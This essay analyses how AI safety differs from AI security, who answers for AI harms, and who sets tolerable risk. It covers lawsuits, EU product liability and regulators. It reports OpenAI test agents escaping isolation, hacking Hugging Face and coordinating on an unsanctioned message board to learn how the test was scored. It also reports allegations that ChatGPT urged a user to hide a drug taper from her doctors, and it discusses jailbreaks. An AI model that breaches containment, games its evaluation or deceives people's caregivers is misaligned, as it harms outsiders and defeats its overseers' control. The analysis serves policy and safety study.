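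People who don't know that a system has judged them are unlikely to report it or sue, so most of their cases are missing from incident records. Trout and colleagues' count of lawsuits also deliberately excludes hiring, credit-scoring and facial-recognition systems that do not involve generative AI. A low number of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that such systems are safe.

Telling people about a system would let them challenge its decisions, but it would not necessarily make their exposure voluntary. An applicant who objects to a hiring filter can avoid it only by finding an employer that does not use it.

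## Is an AI failure a matter of safety or of security?

When a hiring filter wrongly rejects an applicant, the cause is usually a mistake. It could also be an attack, if somebody bribed a programmer to alter the filter. Many AI researchers would call the mistake a safety problem and the attack a security problem. But they disagree about where safety ends and security begins, which affects who investigates a failure and what evidence they look for.

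### By intent or by direction

The confusion is older than today's AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) says that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably with context, which causes problems for people who protect critical infrastructure.

One common rule distinguishes safety from security by intent. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates Norway's offshore oil and gas industry, says in *Security* (2023) that safety is about preventing accidents and security is about preventing undesirable deliberate acts. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies the same rule to AI. It defines a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

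The other rule distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. For Khlaaf, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the same rule in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, and call it the classical sense of the words in critical systems such as aircraft flight control.

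The two rules give the same answer for most incidents involving a workshop press. Under both, it is a safety matter if the slide accidentally crushes a hand and a security matter if a thief steals the control program. They give different answers if a saboteur loosens the guard to injure the next operator. This is a security matter under the intent rule, but it is both under the direction rule, because the saboteur damages the press and the press then injures the operator.

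### Four cases

The rules sort four AI failures as follows:

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a drug dose | safety | safety |
| A thief copies a company's model | security | security |
| A user gets a chatbot's help with a weapon | security | safety |
| An AI agent breaks into another firm's computers | unclear, because no person meant it to | safety for the agent's developer, security for the other firm |

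The invented dose is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Nobody intended it, and the system harms a patient, so it is a safety failure under both rules. But suppose an attacker had planted the wrong dose in a document that the chatbot reads. The patient would get the same bad advice, but it would now be a security failure under the intent rule. It would have two parts under the direction rule, an attack on the system followed by harm to the patient. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe such chains in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* and conclude that a system often has to be secure before it can be safe.

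Stealing the model is a security failure under both rules, but the classifications differ if an employee publishes it by mistake. That leak is a safety matter under the intent rule but still a security matter under the direction rule, because the company has lost control of something it needed to keep confidential. The direction rule seems better here, since the company would need much the same access controls to prevent either a theft or a leak.

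A request from a user who wants a weapon is a security matter if we classify by intent, because the user is malicious, but a safety matter if we classify by the direction of harm, because the model is undamaged and its answer helps to hurt other people. Bloomfield and Rushby say that safety should cover harm to a system's surroundings, whether the harm starts with a fault inside the system, such as a hallucination, or with a rogue user.

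Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse under security, and their main example is an attacker who tricks a model into ignoring its safety filters. But if a user simply asks and the model answers, nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, so the misuse falls outside their own definition of security. It fits their definition of safety only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer.

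Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and researchers dispute how much it matters. According to Qi and colleagues, critics often point to requests for help with a bomb, to which jailbroken models have given naive and impractical answers, so the critics see little real danger. A security researcher can reply that the developer meant to guarantee the refusal and an attacker broke that guarantee, so the system failed even if the answer was useless. That argument is a good reason to study jailbreaks before models become more capable, but it doesn't show how much harm jailbreaks cause now.

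### What counts as misuse?

"Misuse" also has more than one meaning. In ISO/IEC's usage, an operator who takes the guard off a press to work faster is misusing the press, even if he means no harm. In writing about AI, the word usually means deliberately using a system to do harm. Lin and colleagues also apply it to someone who relies on a chatbot's incorrect medical advice. That stretches the word too far, because chatbots are meant to answer questions.

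Malicious misuse is hard for a developer to recognise. A novelist and a poisoner may type the same question, and the chatbot has to answer before anyone knows which of them is asking. Investigators can use the intent rule to sort past incidents once they have identified the user, but the rule gives a designer little help in choosing the reply. Some users also have mixed motives. Qi and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as a case where people provoked bad behaviour out of curiosity or for amusement.

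Treating misuse as part of safety can draw attention away from other harms. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies made in 2024, focus narrowly on malicious users with access to powerful future systems. They think this focus leaves out harms that can occur without a malicious user, such as unemployment caused by systems just good enough to replace people.

### When the attacker is the product

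In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring their hacking abilities and had meant to keep the agents isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

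METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The intent rule gives no clear answer here. The attack was an accident if only people can intend harm, because OpenAI did not want it, but it was deliberate if an agent's pursuit of a goal counts as intent. METR's finding about the attack's purpose doesn't settle the question either. Someone who breaks into an office only to read a file is still a burglar, so unauthorised entry is a better test of whether a failure is a security matter than a wish to do harm.

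Under the direction rule, the incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its system harmed its surroundings, and a security failure for Hugging Face, because its system was harmed from outside. Both descriptions are true, and each identifies a problem the company can fix. OpenAI needs to contain its agents, and Hugging Face needs to keep intruders out. The direction rule is therefore more useful for this case, although it cannot be used to decide who should pay for the damage.

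It does not tell OpenAI which methods to use, however. Safety engineers often estimate how frequently a fault occurs by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a barrier has a gap which a random action finds once in a million tries, and that 1,200 agents each take 1,000 actions:

*chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,200,000 ≈ 70%*

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that the agents act blindly. An agent that searches for gaps may find one much sooner, and it could tell the others through a shared message board. OpenAI therefore needs security methods to achieve safety, and has to plan for its own product much as a bank plans for burglars.

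### One word for both

English speakers can choose between "safety" and "security", but Chinese uses *anquan* for both, so "AI safety" and "AI security" have the same translation. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this causes confusion in computer science and engineering. For example, "safety-security co-assurance", which means trying to show jointly that a system is safe and secure, becomes something like "safety-safety co-assurance" in Chinese.

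Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for protecting people and premises, as in an arrangement between China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police. Another candidate, *anfang*, is too narrow for subjects like encryption because it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Under Zhao's proposal, laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would explain the new term when they first used it.

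The proposal is meant to prevent mistakes as well as awkward translations. In Zhao's example, the safety case for a driverless car claims that its makers have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could invalidate that claim by bypassing the check on software updates and changing how the car perceives the road. If the review documents use *anquan* for every problem, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask who could tamper with an update. This is plausible, but Zhao gives no evidence of how often it happens.

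Zhao thinks the strongest objection to *anbao* is that *anquan* is already established in Chinese laws, standards and textbooks. Zhao replies that new papers and courses can try *anbao* first, and that the word will disappear if it doesn't help.

Some other languages use one word for both safety and security, which suggests that engineers can manage without separate terms. German has *Sicherheit*, and Spiekermann lists equivalents in Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish. The ambiguity can puzzle outsiders. In *Security Culture*, an English speaker living in Germany wonders whether a *Sicherheitskultur* protects people from danger or stops them from breaking rules.

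TÜV NORD's *What's the difference between safety and security?* (2016), from a German technical inspection company, distinguishes safety, which means avoiding accidents, from security, which means preventing crime. Norwegian uses *sikkerhet* for both, but speakers can be more exact. For safety, Turiba's *Security and Risk Management Vocabulary* (2023) gives either *sikkerhet* with the note "against personal danger" or *trygghet*.

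Having two words doesn't guarantee clarity either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines both terms in English but includes security problems among the safety problems of AI agents. A separate Chinese word would make the distinction easier to express and search for, but authors would still have to say which rule they were using.

### Two institutes change their names

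The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

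All of these examples involve people who deliberately do harm, so the new name fits the intent rule. But under the direction rule, most of the examples are safety matters, because somebody uses a working AI system against people outside it. Qi and colleagues had noted in 2024 that the institute's definitions were compatible with the direction rule. The government kept misuse in the institute's remit but changed its label from "safety" to "security".

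Zhao cites the renaming as proof that the two words are not interchangeable. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said at the time that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that the change was partly presentational. The exclusion of bias, however, was a substantive change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked for a broad definition of safety in 2023, objected that a narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

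People disagreed about the scope of the US AI Safety Institute even before it was renamed. Qi and colleagues describe a panel at which some participants worried about expanding definitions of AI safety, while others said the institute needed a broad scope to meet its objectives. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. The new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would oppose foreign rules that it considered unnecessary burdens on American technology.

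The institute had already lost part of its old remit. Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (2025) reported that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of outside partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". A researcher who worked with the institute warned that algorithms which discriminate against ordinary users could now go unchecked.

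A government can reasonably want a small institute to specialise in weapons and cyberattacks, where it has secret information that universities lack. But a hiring filter that discriminates by accident is not a security problem under either rule. If a security institute won't study such a filter, another public body must be responsible for studying it and have enough access to the model to do so.

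### Separate methods, joint analysis

The best reason to keep the terms apart is that accidents and attacks require different defences. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect changes caused by noise. Suppose a hospital sends a drug pump the dose 50 and uses the sum of the digits, 5, as a simple checksum. If noise turns 50 into 80, the digits add up to 8, not 5, and the pump rejects the message.

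An attacker who wants the pump to deliver 80 can send 80 with a checksum of 8. To prevent this, the hospital has to calculate the checksum with a secret key that only it and the pump hold. No amount of testing with random noise would have revealed the need for a key.

Safety and security also differ in their evidence, for the same reason. Qi and colleagues point out that the risk of accidents is fairly stable once engineers have identified it, so past data can support an estimate. Attackers change their methods, so past attacks are less useful for predicting the next one. For example, chance faults may disable both of a press's independent valves in the same year only once in 10,000 years, but that estimate doesn't cover a saboteur, who could quickly disable both on purpose.

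A single number can therefore be a misleading measure of a safeguard. A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests might rarely give ordinary users a harmful answer and still give one to every skilled attacker. Qi and colleagues argue that researchers should measure these two cases separately, and that failure against attackers does not make the protection for ordinary users worthless.

Khlaaf adds that borrowed terms can give false assurance. In cybersecurity, "red teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond. AI developers use the term to mean searching a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A customer who reads that a company has "red-teamed" its chatbot may wrongly assume that the company has practised dealing with a real attack.

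But specialists who work entirely separately will miss failures that begin as attacks and end as accidents, such as the tampered update in Zhao's car. They may also undo each other's work. TÜV NORD gives the example of an emergency exit, which must let people out quickly in a fire but also keep burglars out. In software, attackers could steal an emergency password meant to help engineers stop a dangerous machine. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users.

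Industries that have kept safety and security apart for longer have started to bring them together. Governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now suggests that the two communities should share more knowledge. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Safety and security must be viewed collectively* makes a similar case for oil and gas, after the war in Ukraine made Norwegian gas more important to Europe.

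Safety and security can be analyzed together without using a single term or a single team. Zhao describes a proposal by the engineers Johnson and Kelly to keep the two kinds of work relatively independent but have the two sides exchange specific information as they go. For a test like OpenAI's, safety specialists could work out what escaped agents might damage, while security specialists assumed the agents would try to escape. The security team would need to know the possible damage to decide how strong the barrier should be, and the safety team would need to know which outside systems the agents could reach.

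## Who answers for harm, and who decides how much risk is tolerable?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and others investigated how it had happened. That left open who should pay for the damage, and who may decide whether OpenAI can run such a test again. People use the word "accountability" for explaining a harm, paying for it, and having the authority to permit or stop the activity, but these are separate responsibilities that different people can hold.

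### How aviation and medicine divide the work

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Under international rules, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and American law bars lawyers from using the board's conclusions in a suit for damages. Pilots and engineers therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes. Courts and treaties determine what the airline and the manufacturer pay. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each aircraft design before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019.

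Medicine has a similar division. Hospitals review unexpected deaths, courts award damages for malpractice, and licensing boards decide who may practise.

Much of this is missing for chatbots, as a recent death shows. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports that her parents allege ChatGPT gave her a schedule for cutting her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose. Her neurologist told the New York Times that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have amounted to malpractice.

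A medical board could have revoked a doctor's licence for writing that schedule, even if nobody had sued, but no board licenses ChatGPT. Wan's parents have sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied that the model was an older one, no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. No court had ruled on the case when City News Service reported it.

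| | Airliner | Doctor | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains a harm | independent investigators | the hospital, sometimes an outside investigator | mostly the developer, which holds the records |
| Who pays | airline, manufacturer and their insurers | doctor or hospital and their insurers | in dispute in the courts |
| Who can permit or stop it | aviation regulator | licensing board | mostly the developer and the deployer |

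Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when one organization adapts a model that another developed. Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose model, adds its own instructions and documents, and gives it to nurses to look up doses. The developer knows how it trained the model, the hospital knows which documents it added, and the nurse knows what appeared on the screen, so each can explain only part of what led to a wrong dose. The developer can withdraw the model from every customer and the hospital can switch off its own copy, but the nurse can only disregard an answer.

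A developer's contract may tell a hospital to check an AI system's answers, and the hospital's policy may assign that task to a nurse. The nurse then has the most responsibility, despite having the least power to change the model. Kroll and colleagues complain that many current approaches to AI safety pass responsibility down in this way, to front-line developers or to the people who use the product.

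### Why the cause is hard to trace

The physicist in Tyler could type at the Therac-25 until the fault recurred. Wan's parents cannot do the same with the public version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from it on 13 February, about a day after she died. Even with a copy of the model, investigators might get a different answer each time they repeated a question, and they could not point to a faulty line of code.

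Chatbots leave unusually good evidence because their logs record almost everything that passed between the person and the machine. Few industrial accidents come with such a record. The New York Times reviewed Wan's chats and found that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times.

But the developer may control that record. In February 2026, a shooter who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and 41 lawsuits against OpenAI followed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI asked the court to keep the full chat history sealed because releasing it could affect the police investigation. The provincial government and the school district, which are among those suing, replied that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts.

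Even a complete record may not reveal a single root cause, because accidents come from a combination of factors, as Kroll and colleagues point out. An investigator can list every factor and recommend a remedy for each, but a court has to decide whether a particular defendant caused the harm. In civil cases, the standard is usually whether this is more likely than not.

That standard can defeat people whom a product really did injure. Hansson's second hypothetical chemical raised the number of leukaemia cases among those exposed from 10 to 15, so for any one patient:

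*chance that the chemical caused the illness = (15 − 10) / 15 ≈ 33%*

On these figures alone, all 15 patients would lose in court, although the manufacturer made five of them ill. The chemical would have to more than double the normal rate of illness before the chance that it caused an ordinary patient's illness passed 50%. The same applies to a chatbot that makes psychosis slightly more common among its users, unless a user's chats contain stronger evidence of a link, such as weeks of encouragement for a delusion.

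A person is often also nominally in charge. A nurse who has seen 500 correct doses will probably check the next one less carefully, and if that one is wrong, her approval will be in the hospital's records.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

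1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control it, because its behaviour depends on what it learns.
3. The person operating it cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

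To be responsible for harm, a company has to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact sentence that causes it. A dog's owner cannot predict when it will bite, but is still responsible for letting it loose in a playground. Similarly, a company that knows its chatbot will sometimes give dangerous medical advice can be responsible for releasing it, even if it could not foresee a particular answer about epilepsy drugs.

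The law often makes people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. This can ensure that victims are compensated, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people who have been harmed also want to see someone punished who deserves it, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be no such person. Daniel Tigard's *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021) denies that AI creates a special problem, arguing that people already have flexible ways of holding one another responsible.

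Matthias's conclusion probably holds for the few cases in which a careful company releases a well-tested system and it does something nobody could have imagined. Few current lawsuits are like that. The people suing mostly claim that the company knew about the danger, or would have known if it had tested properly.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a nearly opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

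In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's inattention while she looked at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers had contributed.

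The state's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. But prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only person convicted, although other people's decisions also led to the crash.

It is fair to reply to Elish that the driver did do something wrong. Her job was to watch the road, and she might have prevented the death if she had. Operators may also watch less carefully if they expect the manufacturer to be blamed, which would weaken the last safeguard. But neither point excuses Uber, which relied on a person to stay alert for hours while supervising a machine that seldom needed help.

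Elish's idea is most useful when the operator lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the harm. Bob didn't have enough time, because his car needed ten seconds to hand over control and had only eight. A nurse who must approve 200 doses an hour doesn't have enough time either, so her approval should count for little when a court divides the blame.

### Software as a product in Europe

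Product liability is a way to compensate people without deciding who is to blame. The injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This helps with AI because an outsider can seldom tell which of the many decisions made during development was careless.

The EU's revised product liability directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the company's own computers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The man whose chatbot encouraged his belief that his neighbours were spying on him could therefore claim for his illness if he had a diagnosis. The directive does not count discrimination as damage, so a woman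 rejected by a biased filter could not claim under it, though other laws may help her.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects it introduces by updating a product after approval.

Several rules make causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This rule could greatly help a claimant who has detailed chats but no access to the model. It would do little for a claimant with only a one-in-three chance of being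 right.

The directive also helps when a product has many contributors. If a hospital's dosing software contains a defective model, a patient harmed by it can claim against the maker of the software and the maker of the model, and either may have to pay the full amount. The two makers can then argue about how to share it. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a manufacturer's liability.

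It is less clear how the directive applies to bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the new directive likewise says that information is not a product. A developer could compare a chatbot's dosing schedule to the newspaper's tip. A patient could answer that the defective product was the software, which produced the schedule for her in particular. The patient's argument seems better, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can respond to a patient who describes worsening symptoms, but courts have yet to decide.

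The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier products. Member states must put the directive into national law, which can differ, so a claimant has to check the law of the country concerned. For example, a manufacturer can normally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

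### Is a chatbot a product in America?

American courts are working out the same question case by case. The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

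The court ruled only that the case could continue, not that the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided those questions.

In the best-known case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This kind of argument is strong in a design case because it identifies a safer alternative available to the company. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026),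 they also argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death of the teenager, Raine, and says he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says Raine told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people close to him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

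The argument about misuse is weak by engineering standards. Anyone who offers a chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some will talk to it about suicide, so forbidding such conversations in the terms of service is not enough. The argument about causation is more serious, because a jury would have to decide what a boy who was already suicidal would have done without the chatbot.

A judge later grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Raine's father opposed it. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported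 the same day that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it calls ChatGPT a dynamic online service, as opposed to a static, tangible product. It takes the same position in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs there have amended their claims, and OpenAI has again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

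Courts may not need to settle whether software in general is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes an approach in which courts ask whether a particular feature works like something product liability law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard. The petition to group the California cases uses this approach in its complaints about ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree, and the way it keeps a conversation going. A company can change these design choices without banning any topic.

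That approach works well when a teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months. It works less well when someone asks one factual question and uses the answer to commit a crime, because the complaint is then about the information itself.

Juries have accepted similar claims against social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) mentions verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 that found companies liable for harm to minors. State governments are now suing over AI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October and a similar one that Florida filed in June.

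The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its harmful products were safe. If they win on this claim, companies will have a legal reason to follow ISO/IEC's advice against the word "safe", because a company that promises safety without specifying which harms it means may have to defend that promise in nine state courts. Iowa's suit also has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

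### Whose threshold?

Companies pay damages only after someone has been harmed, and none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how much risk is tolerable.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI made such a decision itself. It closed the shooter's first account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs say two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

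The court can consider whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly, but OpenAI itself chose the threshold, which balances users' privacy against other people's lives. California law can require a psychotherapist to protect third parties from a dangerous patient. OpenAI's lawyers argue that this duty does not apply because neither ChatGPT nor the company is a licensed psychotherapist. In Wan's case, the lack of a licence is part of the accusation against OpenAI.

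In older industries, the company that creates a risk doesn't usually have the final say on how much of it is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role is only to estimate the risk, and society decides through its institutions whether to accept it.

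Starr also showed why the estimate cannot settle how much risk is tolerable. One person disabled for a year loses as many days in total as 365 people disabled for one day each, but most people would consider the first case worse. A limit on total days lost would ignore that difference. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks that people normally accept. That would allow up to five deaths a year in a town of 50,000. An engineer can calculate that number, but the town's residents have at least as good a claim to decide whether it is too high.

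### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that AI developers have taken over the decision about how much risk is tolerable. They use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that make AI easier to deploy, especially in the military. In their view, developers justify this by citing a race with China and speculative existential risks.

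Khlaaf and Myers West's best evidence is the lack of numbers in developers' frameworks, the documents in which companies say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Conventional standards for safety equipment set measurable levels. At the second-strictest level, for example, a device that stops a press may fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The developers they quote, by contrast, claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but give no probability and do not define "catastrophe". An auditor could not show that such a claim was false until the harm had already happened.

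They also object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set targets. Normally society sets the target, and the safety case shows that a system meets it. If the same company sets the target and writes the safety case, it can adjust the target to fit the evidence.

Their history is oversimplified, though. Starr had worked to commercialise nuclear power and still recommended a risk limit for it. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Democratic control of nuclear risk developed gradually, partly because people objected to arrangements like this. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a limit for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but comparing driverless cars with human drivers is still informative, because people would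 otherwise be driving.

Developers have reasons for setting their own thresholds. No public authority had set any when the first frameworks appeared, so a company that waited for one would have had no limits. Governments also helped give developers this role. In the Seoul Commitments of 2024, the British and South Korean governments had companies agree to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, with input from governments where appropriate. Developers know their models better than any regulator does. Holden Karnofsky argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that companies can try out commitments and revise them quickly, which gives lawmakers something tested to build on.

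These are good reasons for developers to propose thresholds and measure their models against them. They don't justify leaving the final decision to a company that earns money from the release, when most of the people exposed to the risk are not its customers. An aircraft maker also knows its aircraft better than the regulator does, but the regulator still decides whether the design is safe enough to approve.

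### Outside checks

Several outside checks on companies took shape in 2026, including audits in Illinois. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it described and acted on the results, which would help explain harms as well as prevent them. But an auditor who measures a company only against the company's own framework cannot say whether that framework tolerates too much risk.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This comes closest to an aviation regulator's power to ground an aircraft, although developers do not need a licence before they release a model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act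 sets no numerical limit on risk either. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, each developer defines its own levels of risk and must justify which ones it considers acceptable. The Commission can challenge that judgement.

The White House took a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Outside auditors could make the companies' claims more credible. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives the government no new authority to stop a release.

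A public authority could start by limiting particular harms, such as dangerous advice about medicines. Developers and auditors would estimate how often each harm occurs, and the authority would decide what rate is acceptable. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each day. If each person asks one question and one answer in a million is dangerous, ChatGPT gives 40 dangerous answers a day. Some of the other people will have got help they could not have afforded from a doctor. A developer can measure how many answers are dangerous and how many people are helped, but it has no special authority to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm.

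## Does AI safety need one definition, and which?

A public authority that limits dangerous medical answers from AI systems doesn't need a general definition of safety, because it has named the harm. Governments that found an "AI safety institute" and companies that call their models safe haven't named one. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), no single concise definition of safety exists. Workshop participants used the word in different ways, to mean safety with respect to the state of the system, to attackers, or to the people who interact with it.

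Some of the confusion arises because "AI safety" names both a property of AI systems and a field of research. People can agree on which research belongs to the field without agreeing on when an AI system is safe, or the reverse. Similarly, doctors can agree on what medicine covers without agreeing on what health is.

### When is an AI system safe?

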